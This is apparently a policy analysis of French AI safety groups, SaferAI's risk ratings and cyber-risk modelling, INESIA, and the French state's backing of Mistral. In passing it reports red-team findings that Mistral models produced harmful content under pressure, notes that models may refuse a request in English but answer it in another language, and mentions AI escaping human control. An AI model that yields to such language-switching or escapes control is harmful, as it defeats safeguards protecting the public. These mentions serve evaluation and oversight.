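It is harder to show that the ratings have improved developers' conduct. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while SaferAI was assessing them, and both weakened some commitments. xAI dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Google DeepMind removed the names of the internal bodies responsible for oversight and allowed itself to consider how much risk its model added to what competitors' models already posed. In February 2026, Anthropic released a new version of its policy that dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, although it explained its reasons at length. SaferAI's score of 34 per cent is for the previous version. The ratings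 may have discouraged worse changes, but so far they have not stopped these three companies from weakening their commitments.

### Mistral's missing framework

Mistral is absent from the ranking of twelve because it had promised at the Seoul summit to publish a framework and had not done so when SaferAI made its assessment. Five other companies had broken the same promise. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, also lists twelve published policies in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, none of them from Mistral. Mistral's only rating from SaferAI is therefore the "very weak" it received in October 2024, and the company does not appear to have replied publicly.

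Leaving out companies without a framework perversely favours those that publish nothing. Cohere published a thin framework and finished last, with 8 per cent, while Mistral published none and received no score. SaferAI names the missing companies in a footnote, but a journalist who copies the table will miss them. It would be fairer to list them at the bottom of the table with a zero for published commitments.

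The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a broader American assessment, does mark companies down for not disclosing information. It ranked Mistral last of nine developers and gave it a failing grade. Seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey that Mistral and three others did not answer, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk, so Mistral could reasonably question its neutrality. Mistral may also do more internally than it publishes, and as a signatory of the EU's Code of Practice it may have given the regulator a framework privately. But outsiders cannot check this, because Mistral has neither published a framework nor answered the survey.

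### From an acceptable loss to a threshold

SaferAI's criteria come from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), in which Campos, Papadatos and colleagues adapted the methods of older industries to AI. Their main idea is that a company should first decide what harm it is willing to risk, then derive its safeguards from that.

The company first states its risk tolerance, for example a less than 1 per cent chance each year of causing more than $500 million in damage. It can't measure this probability directly, so it chooses a key risk indicator, a measurable stand-in for the risk such as the model's score on a test of hacking skill. It then works out the score at which the risk would exceed its tolerance without further safeguards. It also chooses a key control indicator, which measures the safeguards, such as the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and works out how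 high this must be to bring the risk back within its tolerance. If a model reaches the first threshold and the safeguards fall short of the second, the company stops developing or releasing the model until the safeguards improve.

Most developers skip the first step. They name a dangerous capability and some safeguards, but don't say how much risk should remain with the safeguards in place. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say what probability of such harm it would accept. No company SaferAI assessed states its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity.

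The approach is practical for officials because they already use this vocabulary for other dangerous industries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which lists unsolved problems at each stage, takes its risk terms from an ISO standard. The hardest problem is estimating the amount of harm from a test score, which SaferAI has tried to do for cyberattacks.

### Nine cyberattacks, measured in dollars

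*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much AI adds to the annual cost of nine kinds of attack. SaferAI could not have done this with its own staff alone. Eleven of the report's twenty authors came from elsewhere, including the technology company Cisco, the research organisation RAND and the Alan Turing Institute in Britain. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general method. Its acknowledgements name twenty expert advisers and reviewers. Five of them also co-wrote the cyber report, so the review was not fully independent.

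Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. They range from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to a state's spies who steal secrets. The authors chose attacks that were realistic or already common, and in which they expected AI to help. For each scenario, they calculated the expected harm in a year as

*number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attack.*

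To estimate the probability of success, they split the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of fourteen attackers' aims, such as gaining entry to a system or moving to other machines on the network. They kept only the steps whose failure would ruin the attack. They then multiplied together experts' estimates of the chance of success at each step, assuming that the attacker had completed the previous one.

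As an invented example, suppose 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, and each attempt has four steps with success rates of 20, 50, 80 and 50 per cent. The probability that an attempt succeeds is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 4 per cent. If each success does $1 million of damage, the expected harm is 100 × 10 × 0.04 × $1 million = $40 million a year.

Now suppose AI raises the success rate of the first step from 20 to 30 per cent. The overall probability rises to 6 per cent. If AI also attracts 20 more groups, lets each group make 15 attempts, and increases the damage per success to $1.1 million, the expected harm almost triples to about $119 million, even though no single change is dramatic.

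If a regulator decides to tolerate expected harm of, say, $80 million, repeating the calculation for AI systems of increasing skill can show the test result at which expected harm passes that limit. That result is the threshold. A system that scores higher needs safeguards, which in this example would have to reduce the harm by about a third.

For the real estimates, the authors first assumed that attackers get no useful help from AI. They took the numbers from past cases, law enforcement, cybersecurity companies and expert advice. They then asked how each number would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular task from one of two tests, Cybench or BountyBench. Cybench has 40 problems from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them.

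SaferAI asked 43 cybersecurity experts to make these estimates, and nine agreed. They worked on only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. It had ten factors and five levels of AI skill, so each expert had 50 estimates to make. For each one, they gave a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and how confident they were. The experts then discussed their disagreements in an online workshop and revised their answers. This is a version of the Delphi method, which is meant to collect expert judgement without letting the most forceful participant decide the result.

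Repeating this for every scenario would have taken a great deal of time and money, so a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played five invented cybersecurity experts and produced estimates for all nine scenarios. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values. A computer then repeatedly drew values from the ranges given by the real or simulated experts, which produced a spread of possible annual losses instead of a single figure.

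The AI systems available in October 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional increase was in amateur phishing, which uses deceptive messages to steal money or passwords. No single factor explained most of the increases.

### How much depends on guesses

The method can turn a test score into a dollar figure only because experts estimate what the score means for real attacks. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier paper on the approach, accepts that first attempts must rely heavily on such estimates and notes that the American nuclear regulator also uses expert judgement. The comparison is fair up to a point, but nuclear engineers have decades of records of how their equipment fails. Cybersecurity experts have much less evidence for estimating what criminals would do with a system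 that does not yet exist.

The nine human experts struggled even to be consistent. One apparently overlooked the starting value without AI and gave a figure three times lower. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI skill. The experts' estimates of success rates were fairly close, but they disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, which have no upper limit.

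The simulated experts' success rates differed from the human experts' by under 6 per cent on average, but their figures for the other factors were up to 70 per cent lower. Because the calculation multiplies the factors together, the human panel's estimate of the total increase could be more than ten times the simulated panel's. For example, a regulator willing to accept a fivefold increase in losses from a new AI system would require safeguards if the human experts predicted a twentyfold increase, but would require none if it relied on simulated experts who predicted a twofold increase.

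Some results also seem to be artifacts of the simulation. In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, access to current AI appeared to reduce the harm. The simulated experts argued that unreliable tools might hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original data, and this alone lowers the average when the original range has a long tail of very costly attacks.

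Neither Cybench nor BountyBench measures how well a model can deceive people, although the largest increase SaferAI found was in phishing, which depends on deception. SaferAI acknowledges the lack of a suitable test. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), another companion paper, warns that an attack on one system can spread to others, so a good risk model should allow for this. However, SaferAI estimates each scenario separately.

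The paper also assumes that attackers can use the AI system without restrictions. This is reasonable for an open-weight model, whose safeguards users can remove, but too pessimistic for a well-guarded commercial service. Another unresolved problem is how much of the harm to attribute to one developer. If criminals can choose among ten similar models, withdrawing one may prevent very little harm. Each company could then argue that its own contribution is acceptable, even though the total would be far above what the public would accept.

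Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their best argument for publishing them is that critics can see exactly where they disagree. If an expert at ANSSI thinks AI would double the number of ransomware groups and SaferAI's panel thinks it would increase it by a tenth, they can look for evidence on that point. A company that sets its threshold at "meaningful uplift" is also guessing, but nobody can check its guess. For now, officials could reasonably use the models to decide which tests to commission and which defences to strengthen, but not to set a legal limit.

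The method would be even harder to apply to loss of control. The many past ransomware attacks provide at least a baseline, but nobody has a record of how often advanced AI systems escape human control or how much harm results.

### INESIA's four members

CeSIA works more directly on testing. Its benchmark BELLS, which the OECD lists in its catalogue of AI tools, measures how well the safeguards around language models detect harmful use. But no association can test an unreleased model or see classified information about threats unless a company or a government lets it. A state institute is much better placed to get that access.

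France built its institute, INESIA, from existing bodies. ANSSI knows how attackers break into systems and can judge whether a developer could protect a model from theft. Inria contributes researchers who can develop new tests. LNE has long experience of running evaluations to a fixed procedure, and PEReN analyses algorithms and data for public authorities that regulate digital companies. When the government announced INESIA, it asked the institute to analyse systemic risks to national security, support the regulation of AI, and evaluate the performance and reliability of models. Only part of this mission concerns severe harm from frontier models. Measuring the reliability of medical or industrial systems would also fit the mission, but might reveal nothing about loss of control.

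INESIA's roadmap for 2026–2027 contains eleven projects. The institute cannot hire its own staff, so its four members have to assign their own employees to these projects, and those employees also have other duties. A headcount for INESIA would therefore mean little unless it showed how much time each person spent on the institute's work. Similarly, a useful budget would separate new funds from salaries the members were already paying.

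The British institute began with much clearer resources. The government put an initial £100 million into a taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute recruited researchers from AI companies and universities to test advanced models. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart published results from tests they had run on Anthropic and OpenAI models before the models were released.

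Legal status explains little of this difference, since the British institute is a directorate of a ministry and also has no separate legal personality. But it has one chain of command, and its ministry can recruit staff and sign contracts for it. INESIA's leaders at the SGDSN and the DGE have to agree with each other and then persuade four organisations to lend their specialists. Borrowing specialists did give France an institute with experienced staff from the first day, though much of their experience was with systems very different from a frontier model.

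International cooperation can make up for some of the shortage. France was a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, before INESIA existed. The network has organised joint tests in which teams from several countries examine the same models, including in their own languages, and French evaluators have taken part. This is a sensible use of a small team, because a model may refuse a dangerous request in English and answer it in another language. Joint testing does not guarantee access to the most capable models before release, which French evaluators would still have to negotiate with each developer. The evaluations promised in the Paris Call of November 2026 will make that access more important.

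### What outside groups can add

None of INESIA's four founding members is a non-profit safety group. CeSIA's account of its contacts with the government and LNE predates INESIA, so it is not evidence that the institute later used CeSIA's advice, adopted its tests or gave it a continuing role. SaferAI has methods that INESIA could use, but that is not evidence that any official has adopted them.

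A formal role would be easier to arrange in Britain, where the institute gives grants to outside researchers. In France, LNE or another member would have to sign the contract. CeSIA could then test a set of safeguards for a fixed fee, or SaferAI could prepare the scenarios for a study of cyber risk while ANSSI supplied better data on real attacks. This data would be especially valuable because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often hide their losses.

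The state could also check claims that SaferAI has to take on trust. If a company promises in its framework that outside experts will test a model every six months, state evaluators with access to the company could ask for the reports and repeat some of the tests. SaferAI could keep publishing marks based on public documents, while the evaluators could check whether companies had kept the promises that earned them good marks.

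This division of work would also help with assessing Mistral. The DGE jointly leads INESIA and is responsible for helping French companies grow, so it would be uncomfortable for the institute to announce that Mistral had failed a safety test. SaferAI can give Mistral a poor rating without a ministry's permission. To protect that freedom, any contract with INESIA's members should let outside evaluators publish their findings, with dangerous technical details removed, even if the developer or the DGE would rather they didn't.

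## Arguing for safety while the government backs Mistral

A French safety group that wants stricter duties for AI developers is asking the government to burden Mistral, a company the government has spent three years building up. The government has bought Mistral's products, found it computing capacity, introduced it to customers, and let its managers help write policy. Ministers have also promoted the company so publicly that its failure would embarrass them, which makes them more receptive when it complains about a rule.

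### What Mistral gets from the state

The fullest account of the government's relationship with Mistral is 24 Chasa's *Макрон издигна водещият европейски конкурент на OpenAI*, a Bulgarian translation of a Politico investigation based on interviews with about a dozen officials and people in French technology. It reports that Bpifrance, the public investment bank, invested in Mistral's first funding round in 2023. La Tribune's *Emmanuel Macron tacle l'accord européen sur l'intelligence artificielle* reports that Macron praised the second round in a speech in Toulouse that December. The third round was the largest by any French technology company in 2024, according to Fortune (2025).

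| Round | Amount | Valuation | Notable investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | €105 million | – | Bpifrance |
| December 2023 | €385 million | – | – |
| Summer 2024 | €600 million | almost €6 billion | – |
| September 2025 | €1.7 billion | €11.7 billion | ASML, with €1.3 billion |
| September 2026 | €3 billion | over €21 billion | the EU and Samsung |

Most of the money in Mistral's 2025 funding round was private, and about three-quarters of the total came from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines. In *ASML-Mistral AI*, Laurent (2025) considered the investment somewhat outside ASML's core business. ASML's chief executive denied that geopolitics was his main motive, according to The Star's *Mistral emerges as Europe’s best AI hope* (2025). The round made up about two-thirds of the €2.6 billion that French AI start-ups raised that year, according to government figures in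 Clubic (2026). Because Mistral raised so much of that total, a minister who wants to show that French AI is thriving needs the company to do well.

The state is also a Mistral customer. By early 2026, more than 110,000 civil servants in eight ministries had activated an assistant that runs on the company's models, Clubic reported. That figure is weak evidence of how often they use it, but the contract gives Mistral a respectable customer to cite to other buyers. The armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement with the company in December 2025. A year later, the economy minister, Roland Lescure, called Mistral a "European champion" and asked for more public purchasing, according to Alliancy's *Au salon Adopt AI, l'Europe prêche la souveraineté*.

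Computing capacity may matter more to Mistral than money or customers, because a developer cannot train a frontier model without enough chips and electricity. Bpifrance is a partner in Campus AI, a joint venture with Mistral, Nvidia and the Emirati investor MGX building data centres in France. Bpifrance says the venture's expansion will guarantee Mistral priority access to large amounts of computing, according to ChannelNews' *Campus AI double son objectif de capacité en France à 3 GW*. Mistral has secured a first phase of 96 megawatts, which should be running in early 2028.

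Macron has promoted Mistral almost like a salesman. In June 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told him that Mistral needed the support of France's largest companies. By Huang's account, Macron asked which ones and offered to call them. When Nvidia and Mistral announced their partnership, they named BNP Paribas, Orange, the railway company SNCF and the defence company Thales as interested. Macron had already told television viewers to download Mistral's assistant instead of ChatGPT. Energy Connects' *Macron’s G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and Data Centers* reported that he invited Mistral and foreign entrepreneurs to the 2026 G7 summit to show that there were alternatives to the American giants.

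Cédric O, an early Macron supporter who was France's digital minister until May 2022, is the clearest case of someone moving between government and Mistral. The businessmen who brought Mistral's founders together recruited him to deal with the public sector. He advised the company and held shares in it while arguing in Brussels for lighter rules.

State support can also bring state control. According to Lautier's *Macron, meilleur VRP de Mistral ?*, a parliamentary report in July 2026 proposed a "golden share", a special stake that would give the state a say over any sale of Mistral. Officials are clearly worried about losing the company. After reports in 2025 that Mistral was in talks with Apple, the Élysée and the French embassy in Washington asked the company whether the reports were true, and Mistral said there had been no talks at the highest level. A golden share might stop an American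 takeover, but it would give the state no power over which models Mistral releases.

### Who would pay the fifty billion euros

On 15 November 2026, six days after the meeting on the Paris Call, Macron said Europe should have one gigawatt of computing capacity before the end of 2028 so that Mistral could keep competing. The plan would require about €50 billion over five years, according to *IA : Macron veut doter l'Europe d'un gigawatt de capacité de calcul* (Njeh, 2026). Macron also wanted to reserve part of Europe's data-centre capacity for European companies. According to ABC Color, he described Mistral as one of the few companies in the world able to develop frontier models.

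One gigawatt is about 23 times the capacity of the 44-megawatt data centre that Mistral was building at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. It is also five times the 200 megawatts that the company planned to have across Europe by 2027, according to NVIDIA. In August 2026, Mistral planned to have up to one gigawatt by 2030, but almost none of that capacity existed yet, according to The Next Web's *Five of Europe’s biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built*. Macron wants the same amount before 2030.

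Mistral cannot pay for this from its sales. It hoped for revenue of at least €1 billion in 2026, according to УНН's *Європа більше не хоче залежати від США та Китаю у сфері ШІ*, while €50 billion over five years is €10 billion a year. Macron spoke of "mobilising" the money, which in French politics can mean public spending, private investment, loans or any mixture of them. Several possible sources have appeared:

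- Private investors could finance data centres and rent them out. MGX has announced €7.5 billion for the expansion of Campus AI.
- Customers could pay in advance. ASML, Amadeus, Capgemini, the shipping company CMA CGM and Caisse des Dépôts have signed multi-year commitments to buy computing from Mistral. Caisse des Dépôts is a French public institution, so some of this demand is itself state support.
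- The EU could contribute through its next budget, which member states had not yet agreed. On 3 December Macron asked for "much more" European public money and the largest possible competitiveness fund.
- Investment funds could buy shares. Macron mentioned a public-private fund that already exists and a planned one for technological sovereignty, but gave no amounts for either.

None of these is a budget. Taxpayers might pay a small or large part of the €50 billion, depending on negotiations in which governments other than France's will also have a say.

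The Tech Creators meeting on 2 December 2026 was supposed to make the plan more concrete. Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, chaired it at the Élysée. The Élysée's *Sommet des Tech Creators* (2026) lists the coalition's eight companies as Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. Mistral and ASML promised to develop European computing capacity for advanced models. Mistral would also work with Airbus on designing and certifying aircraft, and with BMW and Siemens on designing and testing vehicles, according to Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026). Another project was a European centre for chip design. Separately, some 80 companies presented about thirty projects worth more than €3 billion.

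The French presidency estimated that the eight companies' projects could add up to €150 billion a year to European GDP between 2030 and 2035. The estimate assumes that the projects succeed, and the joint declaration does not break down the investment needed, as Libnanews' *IA industrielle : huit groupes européens veulent concevoir leurs propres puces* pointed out. The companies still had to choose the first projects, divide the costs and find customers. Macron said that neither timetables nor budgets were settled. The meeting produced commitments to cooperate but left open who would pay for Mistral's gigawatt.

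The firmest money announced that day was for the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which is separate from the support for Mistral. Seven countries and the European Commission launched EFAI as a non-profit laboratory for research that is too long-term for venture capital. Its private partners, including the American chip company AMD, promised €800 million over five years, according to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). Participating countries planned to contribute 100 million hours of processor time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 AI chips running day and night.

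Two separate declarations are known as a "Paris call". The companies' declaration, the Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness* (2026), appeared less than a month after the Paris Call for AI safety and security. Mistral belongs to both initiatives, so it can quote whichever suits the occasion.

### The 2023 fight over foundation models

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in 2021 would have regulated AI mainly by its use, with strict rules for software that sorted job applications, for example, but not for software that recommended songs. This suited products with one purpose, but it left a gap for foundation models, which a developer trains on a vast range of data and other companies then adapt to many purposes. After the release of ChatGPT, the European Parliament wanted to give the developers of these models duties of their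 own. By autumn 2023 negotiators were discussing a tiered system, with heavier duties for the most powerful models.

France had earlier favoured some regulation. In May 2022, before Mistral existed, French officials circulated draft rules for general-purpose AI. France chaired the Council of the EU at the time, and Cédric O was in his last weeks as minister. In November 2023, near the end of negotiations, France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead.

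Under their proposal, developers would publish a model card for each model, which describes what it can do, its limits and how they tested it. They would also follow codes of conduct, and a European body could check whether they did. There would be no penalties at first, though governments could add them later if companies kept breaking the codes. The three governments said the risks lay in how people applied AI rather than in the technology itself.

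Arthur Mensch made a similar case in public. He compared a foundation model to a programming language, which nobody regulates just because programmers can use it to write bad software as well as good. He argued that if the law made the sellers of finished products responsible, they would demand evidence of safety from model developers, who would compete to provide it. He also objected to tiers, because a start-up could not afford the lawyers that large American companies could. Mistral had about two dozen employees at the time.

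O took the argument to Brussels. In June 2023 he had helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 European executives warned that the Parliament's text would damage the continent's competitiveness. He also said the Act could kill Mistral. Some lawmakers accused him of a conflict of interest. According to 24 Chasa, Thierry Breton, the French commissioner responsible for the Act, called Mistral's lobbying normal but said the company was defending its business, not the common interest. Germany also had a national champion, Aleph Alpha, which later moved away from developing its own models.

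French safety groups could contribute little to this dispute because SaferAI was only months old and CeSIA did not yet exist. The reply came mostly from academic researchers and organisations such as The Future Society, a non-profit active in Brussels. They argued that a company adapting a model often cannot see its training data, test it thoroughly or repair it, so the original developer has to do this work. Otherwise, hundreds of smaller European companies would each have to pay for it, and most would do it badly. They also pointed out that a tiered system would affect only a handful of models, whose developers were already spending enormous sums on training.

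Mensch's argument for regulating applications works fairly well for ordinary products. A hospital buying a diagnostic tool can refuse one whose maker cannot explain the underlying model. The argument works much less well for misuse, because a criminal who downloads an open-weight model to prepare a cyberattack is not selling a product and will not ask the developer for proof that the model is safe. The same is true if a model causes harm while its developer is still testing it, because no customer has yet had a chance to refuse it. Safety groups worry most about these two cases, and regulating applications would miss both.

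Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, and the law differs from the three governments' proposal on most of the important points.

| | French, German and Italian proposal | AI Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Main instrument | Codes of conduct | Legal duties, with a Code of Practice to help companies meet them |
| Every general-purpose model | A model card | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data |
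| The most powerful models | No additional duties | Evaluation, reduction of severe risks, reporting of serious incidents, and cybersecurity |
| Penalties | None at first | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Act presumes that a model belongs to the most powerful group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common way to estimate this number is to multiply the model's parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data and then by six. Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, has 123 billion parameters, so it would have crossed the threshold if it was trained on more than about 13.6 trillion tokens. Mistral has not published how many it used, but Meta had just trained a model on more than 15 trillion. The threshold seemed designed for large American companies, but it could therefore apply to Mistral within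 months of the deal.

Three days after the deal, Macron complained in Toulouse that Europe would be the first place in the world to regulate foundation models. He noted that Britain, France's closest competitor in AI, would have no such rules, and warned against losing leading companies as a result. France still accepted the text in February 2024.

Mistral's influence needs the same scrutiny as that of the safety groups. The company had access to the government, and France's position in November 2023 closely resembled Mistral's. France's change of position after 2022 is consistent with Mistral having caused it, but ChatGPT had also appeared in the meantime, Germany and Italy took the same position, and Macron was already worried about overregulation. The final Act exempts open models, except the most powerful ones, from some documentation duties. This benefits Mistral and the many other companies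 and developers who had asked for it. Mistral did not get its main demand, which was that the law should not regulate foundation models.

Later that February, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million, and released its best model without open weights. This infuriated members of the European Parliament who had heard that strict rules would crush an independent, open European company. The deal gave lawmakers good reason to be sceptical the next time a company used sovereignty as an argument against regulation. It does not show that Mistral's case was insincere, because the investment was small and start-ups need distributors.

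### The AI commission and the counter-report

Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne had meanwhile appointed a commission of experts in September 2023 to draw up a national AI strategy. Its leaders were the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure. Its members included Mensch, O and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a well-known critic of the idea that AI threatens humanity.

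The commission published its report, *IA : notre ambition pour la France*, in March 2024. It made 25 recommendations and asked for about €5 billion a year for five years. The recommendations included a €10 billion investment fund, more computing capacity, wider training and easier access to data. The commission expected neither mass unemployment nor automatic growth from AI. Bouverot later became Macron's envoy for the Paris summit, so the commission's outlook carried over into the government's next large AI project.

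A counter-report accused the commission of conflicts of interest and of neglecting risks. The commission's membership at least partly supports the first charge. Mensch's company stood to gain from public investment in AI and from light regulation, and O had a financial interest in the same company. A government preparing an industrial strategy should consult companies, but it can take evidence from them without letting them write the recommendations. Publishing the members' names let outsiders see the conflict but did not remove it.

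Some of the connections are less significant than they look. Gaël Varoquaux, another member, had supervised Mensch's doctorate, but French machine learning is a small field where such ties are hard to avoid, and Varoquaux has since co-written a paper criticising the industry's preference for ever larger models. Treating the report as Mistral's work would also be unfair, because the commission included academics and a trade unionist, and many of its proposals would help Mistral's competitors.

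The second charge, that the commission neglected risks, is partly right. The commission proposed a world AI organisation to evaluate AI systems, which is more than many industrial strategies contain. But it gave far more space to investment and adoption than to severe misuse or loss of control. Its membership may explain this, though the government's instructions probably explain it just as well. A commission appointed to make France competitive will mostly write about competitiveness, even if none of its members owns shares in an AI company. A safety group that objects only to the membership would miss the government's earlier decision about what to ask the commission.

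### What Mistral promised and what it did

Mistral's record since the AI Act is mixed. In Seoul, the company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, but it missed that deadline.

On 3 July 2025, Mensch joined more than 40 other European executives in asking the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. They wanted to delay both the duties on general-purpose models, due to apply a month later, and those on high-risk uses. The Commission refused at the time. A week later, after the Commission had published the Code of Practice, Mistral said it would sign. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

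Mistral's request for a delay was consistent with its signing the Code. Once the duties were going to apply anyway, signing gave Mistral a recognised way to show that it complied. Refusing would have invited closer attention from the regulator and undermined the company's claim to be the European alternative. The signature is also good evidence that Mistral's leaders did not think the costs of the Code would ruin the company, because otherwise they would have refused to sign, as Meta did.

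The Code requires signatories with the most powerful models to write a safety and security framework and give it to the EU AI Office. They have to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce severe risks. Mistral could therefore comply with the Code and still break its Seoul promise to publish a framework.

Outsiders can still test the products. In May 2025 the security company Enkrypt AI reported that two of Mistral's Pixtral models were 60 times as likely as leading American models to produce child sexual exploitation material when testers tried to make them do so. The models were also much more likely to give dangerous information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Enkrypt sells protection against such failures, so it benefits from alarming results. Answers that sound dangerous are also not always useful to an attacker. Even so, such a wide gap deserved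 a detailed public answer.

Mistral has kept asking for lighter rules. In May 2026 it joined the other Tech Creators companies in an article calling for streamlined AI regulation in Europe, according to TechCentral.ie's *European AI initiative aims to narrow the technology gap*. Six months later it signed the Paris Call. It seems more willing to accept commitments that its competitors also accept than to publish evidence that it has kept them.

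### How good is the case for a champion?

The argument for sovereignty has become stronger since 2023. In June 2026, Macron asked Europeans to prefer European technology, at the end of a week in which Europe had lost access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable (Lellouche, 2026, *Emmanuel Macron appelle à soutenir l'open source*). Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said at the December meeting that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year. A ministry or hospital that relies on an American model has to take this risk seriously, and safety groups would be foolish to dismiss it as nationalism.

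Mistral only partly solves the problem of dependence on foreign technology. TV5Monde's *VivaTech* (2025) reported that in June 2025 Mensch called the computing platform he was building with Nvidia "completely independent", but it was to run on 18,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. Alliancy's *Emmanuel Macron presse les entreprises d'adopter l'IA… sans cesser d'embaucher des juniors* (2026) reported that Macron admitted in December 2026 that Europe still depended on Taiwan and the United States, and that it was very hard to make progress without Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Lautier distinguishes between controlling a service and making its components. If Nvidia stopped delivering, Mistral could keep using the chips it already had, whereas a customer of an American AI service could lose access overnight. Mistral therefore makes France less vulnerable to a sudden loss of access,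 but offers less protection against a gradual one.

Sovereignty is a good reason to want a European developer, but it doesn't justify giving that developer lighter duties. France wants its own nuclear industry for similar reasons and still inspects the reactors. Mistral AI argues in its programme for European AI that control over AI and infrastructure is "not optional". A safety group can agree and add that France doesn't gain this control if the developer loses control of its own system.

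Supporters of Mistral would reply that strict rules might leave Europe with no AI industry to inspect. How serious this risk is depends on what compliance would cost. If evaluations, incident reporting and a good safety team cost Mistral €20 million a year (an invented figure), that would be 2 per cent of the revenue it hoped for in 2026 and 0.2 per cent of what Macron wants to mobilise each year for computing. A bill ten times larger would be painful for the company but still small beside the computing plan. Delay could be a greater burden than the expense, because a model that waits three months for an evaluation may be out of date when it is released. Safety groups should have an answer to this, such as a fixed time limit for evaluators.

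The argument about small companies was much stronger when Mistral had two dozen employees. The company has since reached a valuation of over €21 billion. Mistral is still at some disadvantage, because OpenAI and Anthropic are far larger and can spread the cost of compliance over more revenue. But the three governments themselves rejected special treatment for small developers in November 2023, fearing that customers would trust European companies less if codes of conduct bound only the large American ones.

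Open weights are probably the hardest subject for safety groups. A ministry that has downloaded a Mistral model can keep running it on its own servers even if Mistral raises its prices or an American competitor buys the company. Researchers can also study the model without asking permission. These benefits come with the risk that nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public.

How much danger a release adds depends on what is already available. If a more capable open model can already be downloaded from a Chinese developer, keeping a weaker French one private would achieve little. This is a fair defence of most of Mistral's releases. But the €50 billion plan is meant to bring Mistral to the frontier, and if it succeeds, the company can no longer point to better public models. The sensible compromise is to leave most open models alone and require thorough testing before the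 release of those that would add a new danger. The AI Act already does something similar by exempting all but the most powerful open models from some duties.

### Four ways of dealing with Mistral

CeSIA has invited Mistral to round tables. These take little effort, keep relations friendly and may show CeSIA what the company's engineers find difficult. But Mistral doesn't need CeSIA's introductions, since Mensch can speak to the president directly, and a general discussion lets the company appear cooperative without agreeing to anything. A narrower invitation would be more useful. For example, CeSIA could ask to run its BELLS tests on the safeguards of Mistral's assistant and publish the results after giving the company a month to fix the worst failures. If Mistral declined, CeSIA would at least know that the company wouldn't accept outside testing on those terms.

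SaferAI has publicly rated Mistral, giving journalists and officials a comparison the company can't control. So far, Mistral has been able to ignore its poor marks because its customers do not seem to mind them. A rating would have more effect if a public buyer used it, for instance by asking every bidder to explain its lowest scores.

By campaigning for a halt, Pause IA opposes the central purpose of the government's plan for Mistral. Such opposition can be honest and raise questions in public that invited guests are too polite to ask. But it also makes it easy for Mistral's supporters to portray critics as preferring to depend on the Americans. Lautier, who supports public backing for a European alternative, wrote that people should be able to judge Mistral's contracts and results without seeming to attack France. That will be harder for an organisation that opposes Mistral's existence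 than for one that opposes a particular exemption.

The remaining approach is to present safety as a European advantage, which fits the government's language. Macron said in November 2026 that he would never set regulation against innovation, because people would not use AI they did not trust. Some of Mistral's new partners already have to prove their products are safe. Airbus, for example, cannot sell an aircraft until regulators have certified it, so it has strong reason to want AI suppliers that can document their tests.

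The commercial argument for safety doesn't cover every risk. Airbus will pay for a model that doesn't make mistakes in the design of a wing, and it may pay for confidentiality. It has much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop a stranger from using the same model to attack a hospital, because the harm would fall on somebody else. A similar problem applies to preventing loss of control. Customers may therefore pay for reliability but not for protection against the risks that safety groups care about most, and a group that relies entirely on the commercial argument could end up promoting only quality control.

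The state can fill this gap because Mistral wants so much from it. A safety group could ask the government to make public contracts, priority access to computing and purchases by Caisse des Dépôts conditional on a published safety framework and on testing by INESIA before the release of a frontier model. Mistral already promised in Seoul to publish such a framework. For fairness, the conditions should apply to every developer that receives such help, including American ones that sell to French ministries. They would also be easier to defend than a general law, since a company that dislikes them can turn down the support.

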